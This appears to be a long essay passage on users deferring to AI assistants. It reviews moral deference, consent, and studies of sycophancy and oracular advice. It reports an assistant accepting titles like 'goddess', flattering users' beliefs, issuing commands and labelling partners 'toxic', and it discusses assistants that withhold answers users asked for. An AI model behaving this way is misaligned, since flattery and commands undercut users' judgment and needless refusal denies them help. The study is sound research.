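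The difference matters when Leila has information the AI lacks, such as that her son is allergic to the medicine it recommends. If the AI's answer replaced everything she knew, she would give him the drug. Zagzebski (2017) partly answers this in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, saying that the replaced reasons don't disappear and that replacement applies only within the scope of the source's authority. An AI that hasn't been told about the allergy has no authority on whether he should take the drug. But Lange's view is safer, because users have to recognize where that scope ends, and an AI assistant writes just as fluently outside it.

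*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. If that is right, nobody is obliged to believe an AI the way they might be obliged to believe an expert. But a thermometer has no expertise either, and ignoring one would be silly. For someone deciding whether to trust an AI's answer about a drug dose, the AI's record of accuracy matters more than whether it counts as an expert.

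### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Many people who would accept what an AI says about a drug dose would hesitate to accept its judgment that an act is wrong. Philosophers call accepting another's moral judgment in this way moral deference, and they disagree about whether there is anything wrong with it.

Alison Hills argues that someone who defers on a moral question can lack moral understanding, which Hills thinks people need to act well for the right reasons. In her example, a woman named Eleanor accepts that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Eleanor may now have a true belief, but she can't explain why it is true, and she doesn't know whether it also applies to eating fish or wearing leather. Baril similarly objects to Zagzebski that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well.

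Sarah McGrath treats the common unease about moral deference as a puzzle. If moral questions have correct answers and some people are better at finding them, relying on those people should be no stranger than relying on a chemist about chemistry. One explanation she explores is that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but there is no similar independent way to check a person's moral judgments.

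The best argument for moral deference is that it can protect the people a decision affects. Suppose a landlord suspects that he is prejudiced against some of his applicants. Zagzebski points out that prejudiced people often can't see their prejudice even when they reflect carefully, and that outsiders are more likely to notice it. If the landlord defers to a fairer colleague, the applicants get fair treatment now, and they shouldn't have to wait for it until he gains moral understanding himself.

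This argument is strong for a fair-minded colleague but weaker for an AI. The landlord has seen how his colleague treats people, but he can't check an AI's record on moral questions the way he could on doses. If he describes an applicant as unreliable, a sycophantic assistant may endorse his prejudice.

He would do better to ask the AI for the arguments on each side. If one convinces him, he is no longer deferring and has some of the understanding that Hills values. A verdict can also be useful in the same way as a coin flip, because he can learn from his reaction to it. But Cheng and colleagues warn that an AI is less suited to this than a coin because its answer is so confident and specific.

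### Choosing to submit

Raz and Zagzebski ask whether a person does better by deferring. Another defense of submission is that adults may choose it. Sharma and colleagues partly accept this defense. They distinguish deference from disempowerment and say they don't want to "pathologize" adults who choose to give up authority. They also suggest that users' higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

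Raz gives choice much less weight. By Kirby's account, he thinks consent can make an authority legitimate only if the authority already serves the person, or very nearly does. John Locke based political authority on consent, but he also held that nobody can authorize a ruler to destroy or enslave them. An adult can therefore let an AI plan all her meals and still have no reason to obey if it tells her to stop eating.

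These views conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. If a man chooses to obey an AI that gives him bad advice, he may have no good reason to obey, and it may still be wrong for anyone to stop him.

One objection to the defense from choice is that choosing to submit to an AI means little if someone doesn't know how it was made. He may not know that it was trained partly on human approval, which may make it tend to agree with him. He may not know which values its developer wanted it to have, or that the developer can change it overnight. If he thinks he is submitting to an impartial mind, he hasn't agreed to submit to the system he is using.

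The reply is that people rarely know how the authorities they trust were trained or built. Patients trust surgeons without knowing what medical schools teach, and nobody needs to understand how a thermometer works to trust its reading. Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, but the inquiry need only be as thorough as the matter is important. By that standard, a few good dinners may be enough reason to trust an assistant's recipes. Kirby, however, finds other passages in Raz's work that support the opposite view.

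The reply works well for small matters and for facts that users can check, but less well for a user who lets an AI direct his whole life, because by Raz's own standard that would call for a great deal of inquiry. Patients can trust surgeons without investigating them because other people have already done so, which the comparison with surgeons leaves out. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors need substantial ethical training because of the power they have over patients. They suggest standard comparisons of the values that different AI models show in practice, to help people make an informed choice.

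A person can consent to an AI's authority without knowing how it was engineered, but he needs to know the facts that would change a reasonable person's mind, including that the AI may flatter him and that next month's version may give different orders. He also has to be able to stop. David Hume made a related point about governments when he compared citizens to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority if his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Similarly, continuing to use an AI doesn't show consent if the user can no longer get through a day without it.

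### Many people, few systems

Deferring to an AI can be reasonable for one person but have bad effects if millions do it. Cheng and colleagues warn that if many people take similar personal questions to the same few AI systems, their judgments will become more alike and the companies that provide the systems will gain influence over what people value. They didn't measure either effect. The argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

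**Many people ask a few systems.** This is the best-supported step. Cheng and colleagues put the number of people who use conversational AI each month at more than a billion. Only about 6% of conversations in Anthropic's study of Claude asked for personal guidance, but with so many users, even a small share is a great many conversations. The argument depends on the many people who ask ordinary questions such as "Am I wrong?", not on those who call an AI "Master", who are far too rare to change a society's opinions.

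The evidence is mixed on whether AI assistants lead people to similar answers. In a 2024 study, Padmakumar and He found that people wrote more similar essays when they used a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used the model it was based on. Both models are now badly out of date, and the study looked at essay writing rather than advice.

More recently, in one group of December 2025 conversations about romantic relationships, Claude repeatedly described users' partners as "manipulative", "toxic" or "narcissistic" and gave instructions such as "block them". This suggests that Claude applies stock judgments to very different couples. However, the software grouped these conversations because they were similar, so the summary can't show how similar Claude's relationship advice is overall.

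Sycophancy tends to have the opposite effect. If a husband and wife each describe their quarrel to the same assistant, it may tell each of them that the other is at fault. Flattering answers could therefore lead people to describe a quarrel in more similar terms, with each spouse calling the other "toxic", while making them disagree more about who caused it.

**People's judgments converge.** An AI's opinion can influence the person using it. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant that favored one side of the debate. Both their writing and their answers to a later survey shifted toward the assistant's opinion. The 2026 experiments on personal conflicts are newer evidence of the same kind.

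These experiments show that AI can influence individuals, but that alone isn't enough to make a population's opinions converge. Suppose 100 people are evenly split over whether to tell a friend that her husband is cheating. If 10 of them ask an AI and it persuades 3 to tell who otherwise wouldn't have, the split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of telling. For opinions to converge substantially, far more people would have to ask or the AI would have to be far more persuasive, and its answers would have to favor the same choice. To detect such a convergence, researchers would need to track a population's opinions over years and compare people who consult AI with similar people who don't.

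Convergence can also be good, as it would be if every parent gave the right dose of a medicine, but it can lead everyone to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 people face the same series of questions and each asks a different friend who is right 80% of the time, about 200 people will be wrong on each question. If they all ask one AI that is right on 90% of the questions, the average falls to 100. But those errors all come on the same tenth of the questions, where all 1,000 people are wrong and nobody has a different answer to make the others suspicious. The AI is clearly the better choice for a private matter such as a recipe, but on questions that a society has to argue out, such as how to treat a minority, the loss of dissent could easily outweigh the gain in accuracy.

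**Providers gain influence.** The clearest example so far is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which changed the personal advice ChatGPT gave its users. No newspaper or church could change its personal advice to so many people so quickly.

The same episode shows the limits of this influence. OpenAI could change what people heard, but it hadn't intended the effect and didn't have much control over it. It reversed the change within days. A company that wanted to influence its users' values would probably do better with a slight, steady bias, which would be harder to notice. That possibility is not evidence that any company is doing this.

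### Friends, clergy and professionals

People who ask an AI a question may stop asking people they know, because an AI is easier to reach than a friend and often sounds more certain. Cheng and colleagues list this among the risks of using AI as an oracle.

The Claude study gives some idea of who is most exposed. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependency, about a quarter involved users whose other support was absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. Most users had partial support, and a smaller share had plenty. Some dismissed the help they had, saying for example that therapy "never fixed it for six years". In conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users treated Claude as a substitute therapist more often than they gave it any other role, including romantic partner.

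These figures don't show that Claude took anyone's place. A person whose family has cut her off may turn to Claude because she has no one else, and the comment about therapy describes six years of disappointment, most of it before today's chatbots existed. The figures also describe a small, troubled minority of users.

Evidence about wider groups shows little sign of displacement so far. Zheng and colleagues think religious Americans consult chatbots alongside their other advisers, and people who used the sycophantic AI in the three-week trial spent no less time with others. But friendships usually fade over years, so three weeks may be too short to see a change. A person could also see her friends just as often but stop telling them anything important.

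What people lose by switching depends on the adviser. A friend may know Leila's husband and remember what she said about him last year. A priest or imam can put her in touch with a congregation that will bring meals when she is ill. A doctor or lawyer can examine what she leaves out and is responsible for bad advice. Sim and Choo worry particularly about responsibility, because when an AI has influenced a decision about a patient, it may be unclear whether the patient, relatives, clinician or designer should answer for it.

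Asking for advice also helps keep a friendship going, and the friend may later ask for advice in return. If Leila asks an accurate AI instead of her friend, she could get a better answer but end up with a weaker friendship. People who have nobody to ask, or whose advisers are cruel or incompetent, may lose very little by switching to an AI.

The losses could build up if enough people switched. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people and firms invest less in human skills when they expect AI to take over the work. Their argument is about jobs in general. If it also holds for advisers, fewer people would train as counselors or clergy, and those who still wanted a human adviser would have trouble finding one.

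### The link to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. They say economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did the work, firms and governments would have less need to keep people healthy, educated or content, and those that insisted on using humans would lose out to competitors that used AI.

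Culture is the part of this argument closest to authority projection. Harmful ideologies have always depended on human followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas themselves. In their milder scenario, AI companions fill many of the roles of advisers, partners and therapists, and human culture flourishes but has less influence over society's direction. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but marginal within modern states. They call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself". In their extreme scenario, people can no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them.

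Sharma and colleagues connect this to individual users through competition at work. They reason that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If these teams worked faster and more cheaply but produced work that didn't reflect their human members' values, they would still outcompete people working alone, and more and more of the work that shapes society would stop expressing what anyone believes. The study cites an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament already use AI to help write speeches. A member who reads out a speech that misstates her position because she had no time to write her own is like the person with the public comment about the forest, except that her speech may affect a law.

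This link is conjecture. The Claude study measured conversations and has no data on whether human-AI teams express different values from people working alone, or whether such teams win because of that difference. The analysis of speeches looks at signs of AI wording and doesn't show that any member said something she didn't believe. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the Claude study's four authors, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study's support for the theory isn't independent.

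The two kinds of disempowerment can also occur separately, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A translator who argues with every AI she uses and keeps her own values can still lose her job and economic influence to AI. Thousands of people could also ask Claude for permission to sleep while humans still ran the banks and ministries. Reducing authority projection would therefore do little to prevent the economic part of the scenario.

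The larger theory is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes it and similar accounts for what they leave out, and points out that they all assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. AI has progressed fast enough to make the first assumption reasonable for now. The second needs separate evidence, and studies of chatbot conversations can supply only a small part of it. A more direct test would compare what people produce with and without AI, such as members' speeches, against positions they had stated beforehand.

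## How assistants respond to deference, and tests of ways to change it

An assistant can respond to a submissive user by acting as the superior, handing the decision back, or just answering the question. Its training affects which it does, and researchers have begun to test ways to change how it responds.

### What Claude does when users submit

Claude sometimes accepts users' deference. In conversations where it accepted titles such as "goddess", it also often presented itself as a divine guide, according to summaries that Sharma and colleagues published. In another group of conversations, users believed they were awakening an AI's consciousness, and Claude told them they were essential, with lines such as "without ChronΩ I am an NPC" (a video-game character that only follows a script). Claude was elevating the user rather than itself, but it still confirmed a belief that the user had no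 way to check.

Claude also gave orders. In one group of conversations about work, family and romance, it gave commands such as "GO", "STOP" and "do this NOW", and users came back to report what they had done and ask for the next step. In another, it turned tarot readings into instructions such as "stop waiting" and "call tomorrow". Claude gave commands less often than it wrote complete scripts or made decisions for users, and users had usually asked what to do.

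Claude resisted other users. It told people who kept asking the same question that they were seeking reassurance, and it suggested crisis lines to suicidal users who didn't want to hear about them.

The summaries contain little about how Claude usually answered people who called it "Master". The researchers had the model describe what both the user and Claude did for disempowerment potential, but it described mainly the user's side for authority projection and the other amplifying factors. So it is unclear whether Claude tended to answer "may I sleep now" with "yes, you may" or by pointing out that the user didn't need its permission. Anthropic describes the general pattern as "Claude obliging rather than redirecting".

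### Two ways to answer "Should I do a PhD?"

Cheng and colleagues call an answer oracular if it supplies the interpretation, decision or wording outright. If a user asks "Should I do a PhD?", an answer that advises them to do one is oracular, even if it backs the advice with evidence. An answer that encourages the user to reflect, or that provides facts about PhD programs and leaves the choice open, is non-oracular, however long or warm it is.

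Many good answers fall between the two. An assistant that says "I'd lean toward yes, unless you hate working alone" gives an opinion and also tells the user what might overturn it. The researchers recognize that answers lie on a spectrum, but they used a yes-or-no label to keep the measurement simple. Their LLM judge agreed fairly well with two human experts (kappa of 0.64 and 0.66), though not quite as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.72).

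GPT-5.5 gave oracular answers more often than the other models tested on the same personal questions. Those models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. On one of the two sets of questions, the small models were generally less oracular than the large commercial ones. GPT-5.5 also stood out for oracular answers when users had asked only for options or perspectives, so someone who asks "What are some ways to think about this?" may still get a verdict.

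### What users reward

Developers have a reason to build assistants that oblige users. Among conversations that Claude users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for beliefs, value judgments and actions, and across subjects. Ratings dropped only when users regretted an action or disowned a value judgment.

Part of the problem is that users can rate a response before they know its consequences. Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a message to his former girlfriend, gives the draft a thumbs up and sends it. An hour later she blocks him. Unless he returns to change his rating, it stays positive, and a model trained on such ratings would learn to write more messages of that kind.

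The ratings don't prove that people enjoy being disempowered, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. A user may also be right to approve. Most conversations with disempowerment potential show no sign of harm, and a complete script for a difficult phone call can be what someone needs.

### Testing a preference model

Developers rarely train assistants on thumbs-up ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would push an assistant toward disempowering answers.

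The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion. They then instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to be disempowering and had it answer each conversation ten times. They kept the 360 that most reliably produced disempowering answers.

Next, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 prompts, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, imitates the effect of training without changing the assistant. The more answers there are to choose from, the more the preference model's scores determine the result. For comparison, the researchers used one judge designed to always pick a disempowering answer if there was one and another designed to always avoid them.

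The answers the preference model ranked highest were disempowering about as often as Sonnet's answers in general, regardless of how many it ranked.

Suppose 70% of Sonnet's possible answers to a question are disempowering, and a judge picks one of 32 sampled answers. A judge that ignored disempowerment would pick a disempowering answer about 70% of the time. A judge that avoided such answers whenever it could would pick one only about once in 90,000 tries, when all 32 were disempowering. The preference model behaved much like the first judge, although Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

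This result is less worrying than the thumbs-up ratings, which suggested that users favor such conversations. But it also means that this preference model did little to prevent them. Full training can change a model's behavior more than choosing among 32 answers does, so a bias too small to notice here could still grow. Sharma and colleagues propose training preference models to reward empowerment explicitly.

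Their grader was also noisy, sometimes giving different labels to answers with no apparent difference. In other cases, it labeled two answers with identical advice differently because one added something like "but you know best". A developer that trained an assistant against such a grader might get one that gives the same orders with a polite disclaimer.

### Changing the instructions

The simplest intervention is to tell the model what kind of help the user wants. Cheng and colleagues tried this on three commercial models and the four open-weight ones.

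| What the researchers did | Effect on oracular answers |
|---|---|
| Told the model that the user wants to figure the matter out themselves | Fewer in every model |
| Told it that the user wants to build lasting understanding and skill | Slightly fewer in most models |
| Told it that the user wants an answer as quickly as possible | More |
| Had it choose one of these three goals before answering | Depended on the goal it chose |
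| Had it reason freely about the user's long-term goals | No significant change |

How a model responds depends heavily on the goal it infers for the user. When the researchers let the models choose that goal, the commercial models chose a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, while the open-weight models did so at most 8% of the time. This difference may be one reason the commercial models are more oracular. Inferred goals also limit what a developer can achieve by telling a model to consider the user's goals, since the model may choose a fast answer as the goal.

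Anyone can use the first method without waiting for a developer. Ruth, the pharmacist who is thinking about quitting, could add "I want to work this out myself" to her question. But the people who most need this may be the least likely to do it, because a user who has just written "you know better than me" isn't looking for a way to rely on the assistant less.

### Retraining the model

Cheng and colleagues also retrained the four open-weight models with direct preference optimization. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the other.

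Researchers collected 6,821 questions to which a model had given an oracular answer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular answer to each, and marked the new answer as better. Retraining on these pairs reduced oracular answers about as much as the best instructions did, with the advantage that nobody has to remember to add an instruction.

Their main test used only questions that had originally received an oracular answer. This can exaggerate an improvement, because a second answer to the same question may be less oracular just by chance. But the researchers found the same pattern in a sample of 600 questions that they had not selected this way.

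#### What it costs

Less oracular answers received lower quality scores. A reward model (also called a preference model) gave its lowest ratings to the models whose oracular answers had decreased the most. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which the reward model scored as less helpful.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the scoring is partly responsible because it rewards immediate help and leaves out longer-term effects. That is plausible, since a good question can be more useful than a quick answer. But some of the new answers may have been worse, and a reward model's scores can't show which explanation is right.

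They therefore showed 198 people ten questions each, with the original answer and the retrained model's answer side by side. Half chose the answer they preferred, and the others chose the one they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation and form their own view.

Participants picked the new answer 46% of the time in the first group and 53% in the second. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than one extra choice in ten, and the 53% is not reliably above half. So the experiment shows that people judge answers differently when they have their own reasoning in mind, but not that they consider the less oracular answers better even for that purpose.

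The 46% is somewhat encouraging for developers. People preferred the direct answers only slightly, so an assistant that gave fewer verdicts might not lose many users. But the participants were judging answers to other people's questions, and someone worried about her own marriage may want a verdict much more than a stranger reading about it.

Nobody has yet tested whether these interventions change what users do. Users might respond to a less authoritative assistant by thinking for themselves or by switching to one that gives definitive answers.

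### Scoring assistants on human agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on how well they support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through their own actions. It tested six behaviors with 500 questions each. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3 model graded the answers, deducting points from 10 for each fault.

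"Defer Important Decisions" is the tested behavior most relevant to people handing over decisions. A model scores well on it by leaving the decision to the user. In each test, a user asks the model to make a major life decision, promises to act on the answer and gives a reason why the model should decide, such as being under stress. The researchers added the reasons because early versions of the tests were too easy.

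| Developer | Average score for leaving important decisions to the user |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

These figures are average points, not the share of decisions that the models declined to make. A typical answer showed some hesitation but recommended what to do anyway. The hesitation may have little effect on users who already regard the assistant as a superior, since they are likely to hear mainly the recommendation.

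Models from one developer could differ widely. Among OpenAI's, o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 only 3.5%.

Another test, "Maintain Social Boundaries", deals more directly with the roles users give an AI. A user proposes a relationship, such as having the model act as a boyfriend or a financial adviser. The model loses points if it agrees, promises something it can't do (such as checking in unprompted) or fails to mention its limits and the danger of emotional dependence. Claude 3.5 models scored about 89% to 94%, but the Claude 4 models that followed scored 12% to 24%. A developer's models can evidently get worse at keeping these boundaries from one generation to the next while improving in other ways.

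Whether that drop was bad for users is debatable. Someone who wants help with a budget would find a warning about emotional dependence tiresome. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider it appropriate for a companion product to agree to be a companion. They also warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

o3 could have favored itself, since it was both the grader and the highest-scoring OpenAI model on leaving decisions to users. But three other models graded most of the same answers and ranked the models in nearly the same order. When 468 people rated 900 of the answers, an individual's ratings agreed only modestly with everyone else's average (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while o3's agreement with people's average rating was 0.58. People have different ideas of what supports agency, so a score depends heavily on the researchers'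 list of faults.

The tests also use single messages in English, whereas users who submit to Claude sometimes do so over more than 100 exchanges. The newest models tested include GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is a better guide to newer models, though it measures only how often a model gives verdicts.

### What the developers say they want

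Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document, that it plays "a crucial role" in training. Under it, people may rely on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, Claude can write a program for someone who doesn't want to learn to code. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but should help them find support elsewhere too.

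Whether users would endorse their own habits is a sensible test, but it will often be hard for an assistant to apply. Most people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues misjudged their own use of AI, so an assistant that sees only one conversation can hardly know which habits a user would endorse. Anthropic published the constitution a month after the conversations in the Claude study, so that study can't show whether the constitution has helped.

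OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, lists respect for "user freedom" among the things the Spec defines. When OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025, it wrote that models "should empower users to make their own best decisions" by not steering them in pursuit of an agenda, working to understand their goals and giving critical feedback when appropriate.

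Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the model that scored 3.5% for leaving important decisions to users. The score shows how broadly a phrase like "empower users" can be interpreted, but it doesn't prove that the model broke the policy, because the benchmark's rules are not OpenAI's. For example, a model that recommends a job to someone who asked for a recommendation could be respecting their freedom.

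OpenAI has been more specific about teenagers. According to *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*, the principles OpenAI added in December 2025 include encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources, and avoiding both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults. These principles deal more with where teenagers turn for help than with whether ChatGPT should answer a question like "Should I break up with him?"

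### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

An adult who asks "Should I quit?" has asked for an answer. If the assistant responds with questions because its developer thinks people should work such things out for themselves, the developer has overruled her about what kind of help she needs. Some people would rather have a good decision than the experience of making it, and putting independence first is itself a value judgment. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that puts its own value judgments in place of the user's can disempower them "however well-intentioned" it is, and an assistant that insists users find their own answers could be doing this.

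The benchmark results suggest that the worry is realistic, since an assistant can decline to decide for someone and still steer them toward what most people would want. In one test, a user holds an unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. Anthropic's models were the best at leaving important decisions to users but the worst at accepting these unusual values. They averaged 25.1% on this test, compared with 56.2% for Meta's.

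One reply is that an assistant withholds very little when it declines to answer like an oracle. The person asking about a PhD can still learn what programs cost, how long they take and what graduates do afterward. This argument works for people who lack information, but not for someone who already has the facts and wants an opinion.

Few of the donors wanted an assistant that simply tells them what to do, but most still wanted some direction, so an assistant that never gave an opinion would disappoint many of them. Their answers are a reason for assistants to give fewer automatic verdicts, but not to stop giving them altogether.

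Every model also needs some default. Answering immediately suits a user who wants a quick answer, but for other users it can be as wrong as the opposite default. The obvious solution is to ask. Ruth's assistant could say, "Do you want my opinion, or help thinking it through?" and then do what she chooses. Sharma and colleagues' grader counted asking for consent in this way as an alternative to a disempowering answer.

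Asking every time would be irritating, so a saved setting might work better. It could also help people whose wishes change under pressure, like the donor who handed decisions to AI mainly when stressed. If that donor chose the setting while calm, the assistant would be following their own instruction when it held back while they were under stress. They should still be able to switch the setting off so that it doesn't become another authority.

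In an emergency, the assistant should give a direct answer. If a man with chest pain asks whether to call an ambulance, the assistant should say yes rather than list considerations. Sharma and colleagues likewise hold that safety should come before empowerment when a user is in an acute crisis.

Sometimes an assistant also has a reason to hold back that is unrelated to the user's own good. If Leila asks whether to leave her husband, the assistant can say that it has heard only her side. That isn't paternalistic, because the assistant is describing the limits of its own knowledge rather than judging what Leila can handle. A friend who had met her husband twice would be wise to say the same.
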